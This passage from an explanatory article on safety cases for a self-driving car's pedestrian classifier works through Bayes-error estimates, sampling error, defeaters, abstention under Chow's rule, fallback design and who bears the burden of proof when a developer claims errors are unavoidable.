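At least a third of the classifier's errors are therefore fixable, and the claim that they are unavoidable is wrong. The developer's estimate of 3.8% was at least 1.2 percentage points too high.

Retraining alone can't solve the problem either. Any model that uses these camera frames will be wrong at least 1.5% of the time, so none can meet the 1% requirement.

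### Adding sampling error

The measurements come from a sample, so each has a margin of error. To compare the models, the assessor counts the frames on which only one of them was wrong. The original classifier alone was wrong on 220 frames and the larger model alone on 80, a difference of 140. The last column shows what would happen if the same percentages came from only 1,000 frames.

| Measurement | Result | 95% range, 10,000 frames | 95% range, 1,000 frames |
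|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier's error rate | 4.0% | 3.6% to 4.4% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| Larger model's error rate | 2.6% | 2.3% to 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.8% |
| Difference between the models | 1.4 points | 1.1 to 1.7 points | 0.3 to 2.5 points |
| Annotators' disagreement | 3.0% | 2.7% to 3.4% | 2.1% to 4.3% |
| Lower bound on the Bayes error | 1.5% | At least 1.4% | At least 1.1% |

With 10,000 frames, both conclusions hold, since at least 1.1 points are fixable and the Bayes error is above 1%. With 1,000 frames, the larger model is still probably better, but the fixable part could be as small as 0.3 points. The lower bound on the Bayes error would also be so close to 1% that a minor fault in the labels could overturn the conclusion about retraining.

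These ranges assume the frames are independent. If they come from only 50 drives, the true ranges are wider. The developer can estimate them by drawing 50 drives at random, with repeats allowed, recalculating every figure, and doing this a few thousand times.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Safety cases often separate claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as what establishes facts, and an argument as the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Here the argument is the arithmetic above, and it works only under certain assumptions.

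| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.1 points of the 4.0% are fixable | The larger model makes 140 fewer errors on the same 10,000 frames | The road labels are right, the frames match the route, and nobody used them to train or choose a model |
| No model can get below 1.4% with these camera frames | Annotators disagree on 3.0% of the frames | The annotators work independently, their answers vary as the truth does, and the frames match the route |

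"Vary as the truth does" means that if a pedestrian is present on 70% of the occasions that produce a certain frame, 70% of annotators would label it "pedestrian".

Safety engineers call an objection that could overturn a claim a defeater. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, 2025) sorts real examples into seven broad categories, because engineers usually search for defeaters without a structured method. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form that records the claim under attack, the assumptions behind the objection, what would trigger the problem, the response, and the risk that remains. The paper also reports that several published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." A useful objection explains how the claim would fail and, if possible, by how much.

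| Assumption | Objection that would defeat it | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' answers vary as the truth does | They share a mistake or press wrong keys | How often they differ from the road labels |
| The test frames match the route | Difficult frames are too common or too rare | Logs of how often each condition occurs on the route |
| The road labels are right | Lidar and later frames missed some people | A hand check of the 300 frames on which only one model was wrong |
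| Nobody used the test frames to choose a model | The larger model won by luck among many | One more test on fresh frames |
| The embedding keeps everything relevant (the developer's own estimate) | It discards faint figures | Similar estimates from other embeddings, and no model with a lower error rate |

The developer's estimate has already failed the last test, because the larger model has a lower error rate. If adding reference frames lowers the estimate, distant neighbours were at least part of the reason it was too high.

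Wrong key presses are the most serious threat to the claim about retraining. If each annotator pressed the wrong key on a random 1% of frames, these slips would account for about two thirds of the disagreement, and the lower bound would fall from 1.5% to 0.5%. Even a slip rate of 0.6% would lower the bound to below 1%.

Reviewers can check this against the road labels. If the frames are ambiguous and the answers vary as the truth does, an annotator should differ from the road label about as often as from another annotator, on 3.0% of frames. If the frames are clear and all the disagreement comes from slips, the figure should be about 1.5%, because only one of the two labels can contain a slip. A figure well above 3.0% suggests a shared mistake, such as overlooking people in dark coats. A mixture of slips and shared mistakes could also produce 3.0%, so reviewers should look at the disputed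 frames too.

A poor match between the test set and the route could also defeat the claim about retraining. If ambiguous frames were twice as common in the test set as on the route, annotators would disagree on only 1.5% of frames from the route, and the lower bound for the route would be 0.8%.

The claim that some errors are fixable is much harder to defeat. The larger model leads by 140 frames, and correcting a road label can reduce that lead by at most two. To erase the lead, at least 70 of the 300 labels on which the models differ would have to be wrong, all in the larger model's favour.

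### Why unavoidable doesn't mean acceptable

Suppose the developer then collects many labels for each frame and finds that 7.1% of frames are ambiguous and the rest are clear. In half of the ambiguous frames, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.7, and in the other half it is 0.3. The best classifier is wrong on 30% of these frames, so the Bayes error is 7.1% × 0.3, or 2.1%. This fits the earlier measurements, because two independent labels would disagree on 7.1% × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 3.0%, of all frames. Of the original classifier's 4.0 points of error, 1.9 are fixable. Of the larger model's 2.6 points, 0.5 are fixable.

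The other 2.1 points are unavoidable as a total, but the mix of errors can change. At the lowest possible error rate, about half of the errors are missed pedestrians, which occur in 1.1% of all frames. The developer could eliminate these misses by having the model always answer "pedestrian" for ambiguous frames, but false alarms would then rise from 1.1% to 3.6% of frames. Whether that is better depends on what the car does after an alarm, so the developer can't call the misses unavoidable without explaining why it rejected this option.

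The error rate for single images is also a poor guide to how often the whole system fails. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works from the system's safety target down to the model, using a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Under the target, the system may fail to recognise a sign at most once in 5,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six. If the model misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the system fails to confirm it only about once in 20,000 times.

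But if glare hides the sign in all 12 images, the misses occur together and the same model fails one time in ten. Pai acknowledges that successive images aren't independent. The paper uses independence only to set the requirements, and says developers must verify them on realistic sequences. As with the stop signs in fog, the pedestrian classifier's errors are more dangerous if they are concentrated in a few encounters, and ambiguity makes that likely.

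### Changing the system

Once the Bayes error exceeds the requirement, the developer has to change the task or add something around the model.

Adding a sensor can lower the Bayes error because it changes the input. Suppose a thermal camera resolves four fifths of the ambiguous frames. The Bayes error falls to 0.4%, and the larger model's error rate falls to 0.9% if it makes no new mistakes. The original classifier would still be wrong on 2.3% of frames, so the new sensor doesn't remove the need for a better model.

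Combining sensors can also amplify the errors they share when one of them is out of calibration. Gohar and colleagues describe a drone that combines radar, cameras and the position signals that other aircraft broadcast. Its safety case assumed that several sensors would make detection more reliable. But in glare or partial cloud, the drone switched back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore", and in two of eight test flights it took evasive action late.

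Narrowing the operating conditions removes situations in which the input is often ambiguous. Suppose it rains in 20% of the frames, and these rainy frames account for 6.0 of the 7.1 percentage points of ambiguous frames. The Bayes error is then 9% in rain and 0.4% in dry weather. Driving only in dry weather would make the 1% requirement achievable, but the car would have to detect when rain starts and have a safe way to stop driving.

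*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows how narrow the conditions can be. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians, and it exists only in a simulator. The researchers limited it to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case for its machine-learning component took 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

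An independent backup can catch what the main system misses, as Volvo's factory-fitted braking might have done in Tempe if Uber had left it on. Suppose a camera system misses 2% of pedestrians and a radar backup misses 5%. If the misses are unrelated, only 0.1% of pedestrians are missed by both. If heavy rain makes both fail in 1% of encounters, the combined miss rate is at least 1%, ten times as high. Two models trained on the same faulty labels may also make the same errors. Separate hardware is therefore not enough to show independence. The developer has to test both systems on the same encounters and count how often they fail together.

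### Abstaining and Chow's rule

A classifier can also abstain, which means giving no answer and passing the input to a fallback, such as slowing down. Suppose both models always choose the likelier answer for ambiguous frames, so all their fixable errors are on clear ones. Abstaining on every ambiguous frame then removes 2.1 points of error from each model.

| Model | Wrong answers if it answers every frame | Wrong answers if it refers ambiguous frames |
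|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| Larger model | 2.6% | 0.5% |

Only the larger model with referral meets the 1% requirement. A better model and abstention solve the problem together, but neither does so alone.

Chow's rule, published in 1970, determines when a classifier should abstain. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a referral cost k. Answering costs, on average, 1 minus the largest class probability, so the classifier should refer an input x if

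largest class probability of x ≤ 1 − k

With two classes, this means abstaining when η(x) lies between k and 1 − k. Referring the ambiguous frames is therefore worthwhile if a referral counts as less than 0.3 of an error. At k = 0.1, it cuts their average loss from 2.1 to 0.7 units per 100 frames. If k is above one half, abstaining never reduces the average loss, because choosing the more likely class is right at least half the time.

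The version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the referral cost to vary with the input. That suits driving, because slowing down may do little harm on an empty road but much more with a lorry close behind.

Unequal penalties for misses and false alarms change the answer. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for slowing down. For a frame with a 70% chance of a pedestrian, answering "pedestrian" has the lowest average penalty, 0.3. At 30%, slowing down is best, because the average penalty is 0.7 for "pedestrian" and 30 for "no pedestrian". With these penalties, the car should slow down whenever the probability is between 0.5% and 50%. A rule that penalised both errors equally would let the car continue at full speed in many of those frames.

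Some developers will find it hard to express injuries and delays in the same units. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative without a referral cost, in which the developer sets a target error rate and refers only as many inputs as needed to meet it. If at most 1% of the larger model's answers may be wrong, it has to refer about 5.5% of frames instead of 7.1%.

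Chow's rule uses the true class probabilities, which nobody knows. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need them exactly, since with k at 0.2 the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But large errors can change the decision. An overconfident model might give 0.95 to frames whose true probability is 0.7, and with k at 0.1 it would answer them all instead of rejecting them. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier research that found the rule did poorly when the probabilities were badly wrong and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

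Ordering the frames correctly is just as important. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real models with an ideal one that refers all of its wrong answers and nothing else. An ideal version of the larger model would refer only 2.6% of frames. No real system can do this, because nothing in an ambiguous frame shows whether the likelier answer is wrong this time, so the model has to refer all 7.1%.

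They attribute the shortfall to ambiguity, a model that is too limited, poor ranking of inputs by confidence, small samples and changed conditions. Rescaling the confidence scores does little for the ranking. If a model is more confident about a smudge than about a clear figure, it will still be more confident about the smudge after rescaling lowers every score. Combining several models or using richer features can change the ranking.

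The five causes make a good checklist, but the formula is less suitable for calculating how much each contributes. When the model correctly calls a clearly empty road empty, the paper's term for a limited model equals 1, but it should be 0. Rabanser and Papernot also suggest collecting extra labels to reduce the part due to ambiguity. That can remove noise from the labels without making a dark frame clearer.

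In the example, the larger model has to recognise about three quarters of the ambiguous frames to keep wrong answers below 1% of all frames. Real systems may not detect when they lack a clear view. Transport Topics reported that when NHTSA moved its investigation of Tesla's driver assistance to a more advanced stage, the concern was that the system doesn't properly detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

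### What makes a fallback safe

Referral removes errors from the classifier's record, but the system still has to handle each referred frame. With the larger model, the classifier's errors use 0.5 points of the permitted 1%. That leaves 0.5 points for the 7.1% of frames that are referred, so the fallback may fail on at most about 7.5% of them.

A person who sees only the same frame can't achieve that, because even the best possible guess is wrong 30% of the time. The fallback needs more information, more time or an action that is safe whichever answer is right. Slowing down can provide all three if the car is still far enough away.

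It also has to handle the number of referrals. At 10 frames per second, 7.1% is about 43 frames a minute. Many will be consecutive, but a driver still couldn't take over every time. An automatic response, such as a gentle reduction in speed, is more realistic.

Unnecessary hard braking can be fatal. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver could often brake if the system missed a pedestrian, but would have no chance to counteract "ghost braking", when the car brakes for someone who isn't there. SMIRK therefore doesn't brake if the camera image looks too unlike its training data. This is reasonable for a system that assists an attentive driver, but in a driverless car the same rule could mean that nobody brakes for a pedestrian in unusual clothing.

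Developers have to test the fallback on referred inputs, which are harder than average. In the example, 39 independent referrals without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the fallback fails on less than 7.5% of referred inputs. The referrals tested should cover the whole range of conditions, because success in light rain doesn't show that the fallback can handle glare.

### Incentives and the burden of proof

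A developer has an incentive to call errors unavoidable, because it can then stop paying for development, launch sooner and, after a crash, deny that it could have done better. It also chooses the embedding, the annotators and the test frames, so it can try several estimates of unavoidable error and report the highest. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer leaves out or misclassifies objections to make a safety case look stronger. The fictitious developer could list a dozen minor objections about sample size and omit the one about its embedding.

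People without a financial interest can reach the same conclusion too soon. Two days after the Tempe crash, police chief Sylvia Moir called it "unavoidable" in an interview, although her department's investigation had just begun, according to Phoenix New Times.

Lee and colleagues describe a division of labour in which developers show that their design and testing address the risks, and regulators check the case before approval. This doesn't settle who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. If the claim is that failures are unavoidable, the developer should lose, because it has the data and can train a larger model, while an assessor often has neither the data nor the computing power. Mistaken claims of this kind are also hard to catch.

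One objection is that this burden of proof is impossible to meet. With one label per input, no test can prove that an error is irreducible, and even with repeated labels the conclusion depends on assumptions. But the developer doesn't have to prove that errors are irreducible to get approval. It can show that the risk is acceptable and record the remaining failures as possibly fixable. It has to show that errors are irreducible only if it relies on that claim, for example to stop looking for improvements or to justify a looser requirement.

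How much proof an assessor demands should also depend on what the claim is used to justify. In the example, the developer could use the claim that retraining can't reach 1% to justify buying a thermal camera. If the claim is wrong, the developer has wasted some money but the car is no less safe, so moderate evidence is enough. The developer could also use the claim to argue for raising the limit to 2.6%. In that case, a wrong claim would expose people to errors that a better model would have removed, so the assessor should insist on checking the annotators' slips first.

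### Questions for an assessor

1. Which inputs, labels, operating conditions and costs does the claimed limit apply to, and does the model's error rate use the same ones?
2. Is the figure a lower bound, an upper bound or a best guess, and how much allowance does it make for sampling error?
3. What is the lowest error rate anyone has achieved on these test data, and how hard did they try to improve it?
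4. How often do annotators disagree with each other, and how often with what was really there?
5. Which other estimates did the developer calculate, and why did it leave them out?
6. In which conditions do the remaining failures occur, and do they come in runs?
7. Which sensors, restrictions and backups did the developer reject, and why?
8. What does the system do when it abstains, and how often does that fail on the inputs it refers?
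9. What result would make the developer withdraw the claim?
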